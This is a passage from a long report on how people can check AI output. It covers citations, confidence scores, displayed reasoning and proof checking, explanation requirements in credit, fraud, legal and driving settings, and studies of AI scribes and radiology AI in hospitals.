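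Citations can also raise people's confidence in an answer they haven't checked. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even when the citations were random ones from earlier questions. People who checked the citations reported less trust.

In everyday use, chatbot answers often include no source that people can open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots from 2025 and earlier. Among answers that users could have checked or disputed, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, though the records may lack some links that users saw. When users asked the same chatbot for evidence, its reply was another claim they had to check.

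More detailed links may not be enough either. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches them with evidence from scientific papers and marks those without support. Among 26 researchers, the tool lowered trust in the AI compared with ordinary citations, but it did not lead them to edit the AI's text more. The paper attributes this to time pressure and the mental burden of the task, and participants found the display cluttered. The amount of editing is a rough measure of checking, since good text needs few changes, but the tool does not seem to have made checking easy enough to change what people did.

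### Stated uncertainty

At best, a confidence score helps people judge how likely an error is, so that they can check where it is worth the effort. It does not make any single check easier, and people have to read it correctly for it to help. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, some people read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right. One person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, which would make a further check unnecessary.

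The same paper reports an experiment in which 5,151 people each rated a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Some saw a sign of the AI's confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Among these people, answers marked as high-confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked as low-confidence scored 3.62. The meaningless label affected people's judgment about as much as a real error did, though both effects were small.

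Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people. Participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

A confidence score that people understand is still of little use if they can't do better than the AI on cases where it is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so confidence scores did not improve their decisions. In the Wikipedia fact-checking experiment, people beat the AI on the statements it was least sure about, but they could search the web.

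### Displayed reasoning

Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and some products show users this reasoning or a summary of it. It looks like the working in a maths exam, which an examiner can check line by line. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether it helps people who mostly can't solve the problem themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates eight hard science and maths problems each, with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement of an answer.

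| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while displayed reasoning and one-sided arguments merely persuade them, but the figures only partly support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people as much as the two-sided arguments did. The groups were also so small that a difference of seven points is about seven judgments. None of the explanations raised people's accuracy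 far above the 50% they could have scored by guessing, so none made the answers easy to verify. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly.

Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to neglect information that they have and the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people choose job candidates from scores for education and experience, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. In the second half, people also saw a personality score, which they knew the AI did not have. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The personality score raised accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning but by only 15.0 with long reasoning. Part of this gap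 may arise because reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half. The AI's reasoning covered only education and experience, so it could not help people weigh the personality score. Here, it increased agreement without making the answer easier to check.

Displaying a model's reasoning more clearly helps people follow it, but doesn't necessarily help them judge the answer. *ReTrace* (2025) turned a model's reasoning into interactive diagrams. Users understood the structure of the reasoning better, but they judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly whether they saw a diagram or plain text. The answers were easy to verify directly, so there was little room for improvement.

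### Checking without understanding

In mathematics, people can now be sure that an answer is right without understanding why. Mathematicians can write a proof as code in Lean, a proof assistant, and the computer checks that every step follows. Lean reduces the need for repeated checking by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

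The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on four grounds. First, the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Second, dozens of people confirmed that the code compiles. Third, two independent tools verified that the code proves exactly that statement. Fourth, several checking programs written in different programming languages found the proof valid.

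When a program checks a proof, the only mathematics a person has to read is the statement being proved, which is tiny compared with the proof. This kind of check needs an exact statement to prove, and most work doesn't have one. A program can confirm that nine days at £10 a day comes to £90, but not that a letter treats a tenant fairly.

Understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files also finished on 21 November without errors. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from AI. A day after the check finished, the guide was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released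 no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can already rely on the certificate if they need the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another argument, but they have to understand the proof's ideas before using them on a different problem. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling those ideas to take years.

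## How requirements differ between fields of use

How much people need to understand and check an AI system, and how much they can, depends on what they use it for. A lawyer may have days to check the citations in a court filing, while a bank that screens card payments for fraud has a fifth of a second for each payment.

### What sets the requirement

Six features of a field matter most: the time available for each decision, how serious an error is and whether anyone can reverse it, how soon the correct answer becomes known, the user's expertise, the number of cases, and who needs an explanation. Most of them matter because they affect whether the checking condition, c < d · p · L, is met.

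A three-minute check is useless if the decision takes effect in ten seconds, however large the loss L. This loss is smaller when an error can be undone. A bank can unblock a card in a minute, but nobody can undo a car crash. The chance d that a check finds an error depends on the user's expertise and on whether the truth is available yet. A lawyer can look up a court case immediately, while a lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. The total checking effort is the effort per check, c, times the number of cases.

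The purpose of an explanation depends on who needs it. A loan officer wants to know whether to approve the loan, the applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake, and an auditor wants to know whether the bank makes the same mistake repeatedly.

All six depend on the use rather than the product. The same chatbot can suggest a recipe and draft a court filing, and these two uses need very different checks.

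### Source, depth and scope

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) sorts explanations along three dimensions, so that people who specify a system can say which kind they need.

| Dimension | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where the reasons come from | Post-hoc rationalisation: an observer or a second program infers them | Introspective: they come from the process that made the decision |
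| Depth: how far back they go | Attribute: the facts that counted in this case | Model: also how training produced the system's way of deciding |
| Scope: what they cover | Justification: particular decisions | Teaching: how the system decides more generally |

The source of an explanation matters because a rationalisation can fit every past decision but not the next one. A reader may be unable to tell it from the real reason.

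Sheh and Monteath further divide attribute explanations into those that only identify the facts a system used ("Your income and your debts counted") and those that show how it used them ("We refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income"). Neither kind shows an engineer why the system came to decide that way. In the paper's example, a military robot mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A highlighted image shows which part of the turtle misled the robot, but only an explanation that goes back to the training data suggests where the robot will make the same mistake again.

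A plausible reason can be enough for someone surprised by a service robot's detour, but accident investigators and regulators need the true reason, based on how the model works internally. A simple type of model doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. A decision tree that compares one number at a time with fixed thresholds can't exactly represent the rule "refuse if debts exceed income". It has to approximate the rule with a long series of if-then steps, which can be as uninformative as the raw numbers inside a neural network.

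The scheme's newest references date from 2018, so it doesn't deal with language models, which can write fluent reasons for any answer on request. By its definitions, those reasons are rationalisations unless someone shows that they come from the process that produced the answer. The scheme also leaves out the reader's effort, although an introspective explanation that goes all the way back to the training data could take a week to read.

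### Finding out what users need

Asking people whether they want an explanation works badly. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) point to two known problems. People's answers to hypothetical questions don't match how they behave, and people tend to say yes to any explanation offered because they don't think of its drawbacks. The second problem, the "why-not mentality", produces cluttered screens.

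The method used to ask people what they need also affects their answers. In an industrial case study that Obaidi and colleagues cite, interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs for the time spent. Surveys collected more needs in total, but with more repetition. People came up with more needs, and more varied ones, when they first answered freely and then saw a list of categories.

Another approach is to put people in a situation and ask what they would want to know. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes doing this with 16 people, using scenarios from the nuclear industry. The paper recommends consulting everyone whose trust depends on the explanations, including regulators.

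Someone then has to turn the need into a requirement that developers can build and test. One requirement in the study by Obaidi and colleagues called for in-app explanations to make a maths app's interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to tell whether they worked. A better requirement, for a bank, might read: "When the system blocks a card payment, the app shows the cardholder the reason and one way to proceed. In testing, nine out of ten users can say what to do next."

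Obaidi and colleagues drew up ten properties of a good requirement, such as being unambiguous and verifiable, and built them into a writing tool that uses a language model. Six practitioners wrote requirements 23.5% faster with it, and 18 developers rated the results about the same as requirements written by hand. Developers ranked correctness highly, but it is not among the ten properties because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what users need, so a clear, testable requirement can still specify the wrong explanation.

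### Consumer credit

An automated system can score a loan application in seconds, but explaining the result is less urgent. In the United States, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. Unlike a professional who handles hundreds of cases, the applicant has only one. They can spot a wrong salary but usually know nothing about scoring, so the explanation has to be useful to an amateur.

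US lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant specific reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, interprets this duty. The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repaying a loan. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough without adding "too short".

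The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, and they can give different answers. Suppose an applicant scores these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just pass | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 12 | 13 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income (15 points) when compared with people who barely pass, but on length of residence (20 points) when compared with all applicants. The CFPB accepts both comparisons, so even an honest lender has some choice about which reason to put first.

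A lender explaining a credit refusal can't just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If it looks only at references from banks, it should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025, including one about decisions based on complex algorithms. Regulation B still requires lenders to give the specific reasons. A revision of the regulation took effect in July 2026, but the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not notices.

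EU law goes further. In Austria, a phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. CK asked how the agency had reached this result. According to the judgment, which BAILII reproduces, the agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this information was not enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

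The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that people whose credit is assessed automatically have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must be able to understand which data the system used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because the applicant could not follow it. Telling applicants how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. The lender must provide an explanation even if the system is complex.

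In Sheh and Monteath's terms, US and EU law both require reasons from the real decision process, but a US notice only has to identify the facts, while an EU explanation has to show how the system used them.

The Court also ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. That institution then does part of the checking and can appoint an expert. The process can take a long time. CK waited more than five years between the Austrian ruling and the European one.

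### Do technical explanations help applicants?

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that explainable AI methods mostly don't meet the needs of law. Developers created these methods to find faults in their own models. A loan applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40% to a refusal can't do anything with the number. Average weights can also mislead, because income may carry half the weight across all applications even when credit history decided a particular refusal. In earlier studies that Górski cites, lawyers and tax specialists found the output of such methods alien to the way they work.

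Górski compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judge to give reasons that refer to the facts and the law, not to describe which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the hearing. A judge who relies on an expert witness still has to give those reasons. Górski therefore wants lenders to justify a refusal with the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them.

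There are two good objections to this. The evidence comes mostly from lawyers and tax specialists, not from people who had applied for credit. Some technical explanations are also easy to understand. For example, a technical method can produce the statement "We would have approved the loan if your monthly debts had been €200 lower", and an applicant can check the debts and perhaps pay some off. Górski acknowledges such methods, and the Court of Justice said this kind of information may be sufficient.

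The stronger reply is that a justification can be persuasive and false. The information CK received implied that her credit was good, but her actual profile led to a refusal. A lender could write a well-argued letter giving reasons that played no part in its decision, and the applicant would waste time contesting them. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit mistakes. But in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, reading an argument for an AI's answer did little to help people judge whether the answer was right.

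Górski's proposal is less radical than the paper's title suggests, because it adds a legal justification to the technical explanation. That seems right, provided the justification is derived from the explanation. Applicants need reasons in terms of their own circumstances and the lender's rules, and those reasons have to come from what the system did.

Applicants can't tell from their own explanations, even true and readable ones, whether a lender's system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two people who differ only in such a characteristic. Both get the loan, but the system penalises one more heavily for debt and counts the other's income more favourably. Neither sees the other's explanation. Finding the pattern requires someone who can compare many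 cases and who doesn't rely on the explanations alone, since a lender can manipulate some explanation methods to hide discrimination.

### Payment fraud

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud detection system at a European retail bank. The system scores about 4.2 million card payments a day and has 200 milliseconds for each, including any explanation. If people spent ten seconds checking each payment, the bank would need about 1,460 staff working eight-hour shifts, and every customer would have to wait for the check.

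So people review only exceptions. About 0.08% of the payments are fraudulent, or 3,360 a day. In tests, the system caught 83% of fraud, and 71% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. If it performs as well in use, it will flag about 3,930 payments a day, of which about 1,140 will be legitimate. It blocks some flagged payments automatically and sends others to analysts. If each review took five minutes, checking every flagged payment would take about 41 people.

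The analysts' workload is manageable, but they never see the 570 or so frauds a day that the system misses. These make up about one in every 7,350 of the nearly 4.2 million unflagged payments, so random checks would rarely find one. The bank has to rely on cardholders to notice missing money. Blocking a legitimate payment by mistake does less harm, because the customer finds out at once and an analyst can lift the block.

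Several groups need explanations of the same decision. Suppose the system blocks a £300 payment to a foreign shop.

| Who asks | What they need to know | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Is this fraud? | A comparison with a payment that would have gone through |
| Cardholder | Why did my payment fail, and what can I do? | The same comparison, in plain words |
| Engineer | Is the model drifting or making systematic mistakes? | How much each fact added to the score, recorded for every payment |
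| Auditor | Can the bank account for its decisions? | The same record, plus a weekly set of simplified rules |

The fastest of these methods, SHAP, divides the score among the 87 facts that the model uses. It takes under 50 milliseconds, so it can run on every payment. Working out what would have changed the decision takes about 100 milliseconds, and Mestre and colleagues reserve it for disputes and reviews. In their example, the cardholder learns that the payment would have gone through if it had been under £120 and the shop had been in the right country. That would help a thief with a stolen card as much as it helps an honest customer, so the bank first has to confirm who is asking.

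These recommendations rest on the researchers' own ratings, not on results from analysts or cardholders. The researchers give the simplified rules the top rating for auditing, but the rules only imitate the model. Sheh and Monteath would call them a post-hoc rationalisation, which is the wrong source for an auditor who has to establish why the bank blocked a particular payment. The rules can give an overview, but for single cases the auditor needs the record made at the time of the decision.

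### Legal research

Few fields are as well suited to checking an AI system's output as legal research. A lawyer who asks for court decisions that support an argument is an expert, usually has hours or days before filing, and can look up whether a case exists in a minute or two.

Lawyers need to check every case that an AI system cites. If a filing cites 30 cases and each has a 1% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. A spot check of five would probably miss a single invented case. Checking every citation is worthwhile even if the system is much more accurate. If one case in a thousand is invented and filing it costs the lawyer $10,000, looking up each case is worth about $10, which pays for a couple of minutes of the lawyer's time.

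Many people still don't check AI output before filing it in court. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that relied on material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material. Some of the rise must come from wider use of AI and more suspicious judges.

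Penalties have grown too. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) reports sanctions of more than $100,000 on one lawyer in Oregon. Because the losses can be so large and checking is so quick, the checking condition predicts that lawyers will check. The most likely explanation for those who don't is that they badly underestimate p, since an invented citation looks exactly like a real one.

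Specialised tools reduce false information but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Magesh and colleagues, who found in 2024 tests that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. The tools have changed since. *Handling Hallucinations* also notes that one US state now requires verification that authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

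That wording covers the quick part of the check. A real case can still fail to support the argument, and the lawyer has to read it to find out. At ten minutes each, 30 cases take five hours. A link to the exact passage can shorten this, but the lawyer still has to read enough around it to know whether the judge was stating the law or describing the losing side's argument.

### Aviation and driving

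A person in a moving vehicle may have to act before they can finish reading an explanation. The evidence on how long drivers need to take over from an automated car comes mainly from simulators and predates 2025. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and tended to take longer if they had been reading. At 110 km/h, a car travels nearly 800 metres in 26 seconds. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that people respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone.

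Drivers who take the wheel back from an automated system may not steer steadily at first. Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to do so. The UN rules for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop. The car has to be able to stop itself because ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take over, but not all.

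Pilots are highly trained and often have minutes to think at cruising height, but they must make some decisions without time for a check. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system signals a climb or descent, pilots have about five seconds to start following it, and they must do so even if air traffic control has told them otherwise. The system is conventional software, not modern AI, but it shows how a field can manage without a check at the moment of decision. Engineers and regulators check the system in advance, and pilots practise the response until they no longer have to deliberate.

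In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as providing understandable, reliable and relevant information, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. The agency distinguishes what pilots and other users need during operation from what engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need before or afterwards. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

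Luckcuck and colleagues make the same distinction for a robot that patrols a store of nuclear waste. An operator asks why the robot went to point C instead of point B, and learns that its sensors detected an obstacle. An inspector asks why it can't go to point X. The robot simulates the instruction without moving and reports that X is too close to a waste drum. The inspector can use such questions to test the safety rules before anything goes wrong. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest giving the operator less detail in an emergency, because reading takes time needed to prevent harm.

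### General chat

People use general chatbots without training, and nobody has the job of checking the answers, so checking is left to the user. The user is often also the person harmed by a mistake, which avoids the problem of one person deciding whether to check while another bears the loss.

People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The stakes also vary from one message to the next. Someone can ask what to use instead of buttermilk and then whether two medicines are safe together, and the chatbot answers both in the same window and the same confident tone. A bad buttermilk substitute will be obvious once the pancakes are cooked, but a wrong answer about the medicines may do harm without anyone connecting it to the chatbot.

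A chatbot company can't require its users to train the way an airline can require its pilots to, and it can't reserve the product for experts. It also rarely learns what happened after an answer, whereas a bank can see where its fraud system fails from a steady stream of disputes. Most of the effort therefore has to go into testing before release and into making the user's check as short as possible. Links to sources can help with this check, but few answers in the records that Biswas and Lin analysed contained one, and most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened any.

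A lawyer who uses a general-purpose chatbot for research still has the duties of the legal profession. Courts expect lawyers to verify their citations, whichever tool produced them.

### The five fields compared

Hospitals and software teams have different combinations of the same features. In the five fields covered here, the time available and the number of cases largely determine whether a person can check each decision, and the other features determine whether the check is any good.

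| | Consumer credit | Payment fraud | Legal research | Aviation and driving | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Seconds to score, up to 30 days to notify (US) | 200 milliseconds | Hours or days | Often seconds | Usually no limit |
| Cost of an error | A wrong refusal, partly reversible | A blocked card, quickly reversed, or stolen money | Sanctions and harm to the client | Injury or death | Trivial to grave |
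| When the truth comes out | Years later, or never after a refusal | When the cardholder responds | At once for a case's existence, after reading for its meaning | Often too late to act | Sometimes never |
| User's expertise | Trained lender, untrained applicant | Trained analyst | Usually a trained lawyer | Highly trained pilot, ordinary driver | None required |
| Number of cases | One per applicant, many per lender | 4.2 million a day at one bank | Perhaps dozens of citations per filing | Long monitoring, rare takeovers | Many, of every kind |
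| Who needs an explanation | Applicant, lender, regulator | Analyst, cardholder, engineer, auditor | Lawyer, court | Pilot or driver, certifier, investigator | User |
| Realistic check | Applicant checks the facts, regulator compares cases | Analysts check the flagged payments | Lawyer checks every citation | Experts test in advance, the person takes over if there is time | User checks when the stakes justify it |

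## Checking AI in hospitals and clinics

Doctors use AI to draft visit notes and to look for disease on scans, and the two tasks need different checks. A doctor can compare a draft note with their memory of the visit. With a scan, the doctor sees the same images as the AI but may not learn the right answer for weeks, or at all.

### Editing notes that AI has drafted

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a draft note, which the doctor edits and signs. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* (Doss, Aryee and colleagues, 2026) compared how long one hand surgeon took to write notes and to edit AI drafts for the same 68 first visits in 2024. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old. The surgeon took an average of 81.2 seconds to write a note straight after each visit, as usual, and 55.1 seconds to edit the AI's draft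 later that day. Over 40 new patients, the difference comes to about 17 minutes.

Editing was probably faster than it would be in ordinary use, because the surgeon had already written up each visit and knew what the draft should contain. The timings also exclude the time spent uploading the recording and producing the draft, though some newer tools do this inside the hospital's record system.

Six of the 68 drafts contained critical errors, such as a wrong age or background chatter written up as part of the case. If the surgeon missed half of these, about 4.4% of signed notes would contain a critical error. The 26 seconds saved per visit would then be worth it only if fixing such an error took less than about 10 minutes. Nobody checked the edited notes for remaining errors, so the true share is unknown.

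In a much larger study, editing took no less time with AI. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) followed the introduction of an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments in 2024 and 2025. Clinicians used it for about one note in twelve. For the 164 who wrote notes both ways, the typical editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, not a significant difference. Editing time was counted only after a first draft existed, so it excludes any time the AI saved in composing the note. With AI, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note and finished notes hours earlier.

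Clinicians' reported workload fell from 72.1 to 31.9 out of 100 on a short version of the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about how demanding work feels. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered before the AI tool was introduced, and 15 afterwards. The two groups were mostly different people. Everyone in the second group used the tool, so the second score would leave out clinicians who disliked it and gave it up.

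*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tool that gives doctors less to read at a time. At a German eye clinic, the tool used the patient's record to suggest the next sentence of a discharge letter's conclusion while a junior doctor typed. Doctors accepted about 31% of its suggestions. Senior doctors then reviewed every letter and sent it back until it was good enough.

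The 11 junior doctors who chose to keep using the AI sped up from 39.5 to 46.7 words a minute, while the 16 in the comparison group sped up from 41.8 to 44.4. The average number of review rounds per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 with AI and from 1.27 to 1.23 without it, but this difference between the groups was not significant, and the AI users had more room to improve. Thirteen of the 16 comparison doctors had tried the AI and stopped, so the trial compares people who liked the tool with people who mostly didn't.

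### Less work or less checking

Doctors may spend less time editing a draft letter because it needs fewer changes or because they read it less carefully, and editing times alone are not enough to tell which. The number of review rounds is a better measure because a second person judges the letter, but it also falls if senior doctors become less strict or if fluent sentences make errors harder to notice.

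Settling the question would require comparing signed notes with recordings of the visits and counting the remaining errors, both in AI-drafted notes and in notes written without AI. None of these three studies did this. Notes written without AI would not be a perfect standard, because doctors may not carefully check text they copy from earlier notes. In the emergency departments, 18.3% of conventional notes contained copied text, compared with 9.4% of AI-assisted ones.

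Until such comparisons exist, the unchanged editing time in the emergency departments is mildly reassuring. Clinicians spent about as long revising the AI's drafts as revising their own, so they probably read the AI's drafts before signing them. Editing time does not show how many errors they found.

### What clinicians report about workload

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals. It combines results only for note-writing tools, using two or three studies for each outcome.

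| Outcome with AI note-writing | Studies | Combined effect (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2 | 1.29 SD lower (2.16 to 0.42 lower) | Moderate |
| Time pressure | 2 | 1.46 SD lower (2.81 to 0.11 lower) | Low |
| Mental demand | 2 | 1.29 SD lower (3.64 lower to 1.07 higher) | Very low |
| Time spent on notes | 2 | 0.24 SD lower (1.10 lower to 0.61 higher) | Low |
| Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4 | 3 | 0.35 points lower (0.58 to 0.12 lower) | Low |
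| Burnout | 3 | Odds multiplied by 0.47 (0.25 to 0.86) | Low |

A fall of 1.29 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people's scores vary) is very large, enough to take the average clinician's score below about 90% of the earlier scores. But most of the studies compared volunteers before and after they got the tool, with no comparison group. One of the three exhaustion studies tested AI help with clinicians' message inboxes, not note-writing. Gong and colleagues also estimate that at a new hospital, the tool could multiply the odds of burnout by anything from 0.06 to 3.82, so it might almost eliminate burnout or make it much more common.

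Reported effort fell far more than time did. The same pattern appears in the review's strongest trial, by Lukac and colleagues, which randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to neither. Both scribes reduced doctors' reported workload, but only one significantly reduced documentation time, by 9.5%. Doctors may have reported less work because correcting a draft is less tiring than writing one, or because they read the drafts carelessly. The 21 studies can't show which, because none used a validated measure of the effort of checking or of automation bias.

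*Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI documentation, 31 of them from the United States. Findings were mainly favourable in 23 studies and mixed in 12, partly because clinicians had to edit the drafts and worried about their accuracy.

For other tasks, AI sometimes added work. According to a review by Gong and colleagues, radiologists reading prostate scans took 23.1 minutes per case with AI and 15.7 without it, though their reported workload did not change significantly. In a children's emergency department, an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised workload scores from 43 to 57, which the reviewers link to alert fatigue. A tool that helped staff manage massive blood transfusions in simulated emergencies lowered workload scores from 64.5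 to 57.1. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on imaging and decision-support tools as very low.

Whether a tool replaces some of the doctor's work can explain these differences. A scribe drafts notes that the doctor would otherwise have to write. An alert or a marked scan usually comes in addition to the doctor's own examination, so it gives the doctor more to check without reducing their other work.

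### How radiologists use an AI's findings

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied what happens when radiologists have an AI's result alongside their own reading of a scan. The radiologists were looking for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that is often fatal without treatment. The study covered 117,063 scans at eight sites of one US health system, which introduced the AI between 2019 and 2022.

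When the AI found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a preview image highlighting the suspicious area. The radiologist then knew where to look, much like someone checking a highlighted route in a maze. When the AI found no clot, it had nothing to highlight, so the radiologist had to read hundreds of images to confirm the result.

The system recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the highlighted image. The typical radiologist did so for 32% of alerts. The alerts almost always came after the radiologist had opened the scan, so they served as a second opinion. A radiologist who ignored the highlighted image might still have examined the clot on the scan itself, so the 32% measures attention to the AI rather than care over the diagnosis.

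The median time saved when radiologists looked at the preview was only 1.4 minutes, and more than a quarter of radiologists took longer when they looked. On average, they finished their reports in 30.1 minutes when they looked and 52.1 when they did not, but a few radiologists with very long delays produced most of this gap. Radiologists also chose which alerts to look at, so the cases may have differed in difficulty or urgency.

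The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis, including waiting, rose slightly after the AI arrived, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see a possible gain in productivity because the number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. This is weak evidence, because ten scans a month are a small part of a radiologist's work and fewer radiologists shared the scans once the AI was in use.

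### When radiologists and the AI disagree

Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it found one. About nine scans in ten have no clot, and two careful readers working separately would agree on most of those, so the 97% agreement doesn't show that the radiologists deferred to the AI.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped questioning it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they have no independent diagnosis showing how many of the rejected findings were real clots.

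The quarter of radiologists who looked at the fewest previews and the quarter who looked at the most each rejected about 19% of the AI's positive findings. Those in the second-highest quarter, who looked at about 26% of previews, rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least attentive group ignored the AI, while the most attentive group looked closely enough to find its mistakes. If so, a hospital that measures only how often its doctors override the AI can't distinguish those who check it from those who ignore it.

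Disagreement was also followed by more work, some of it for the patient. After a disagreement, 7.2% of patients had another scan within 30 days, compared with 3.7% after an agreement. The AI and the radiologist then often agreed:

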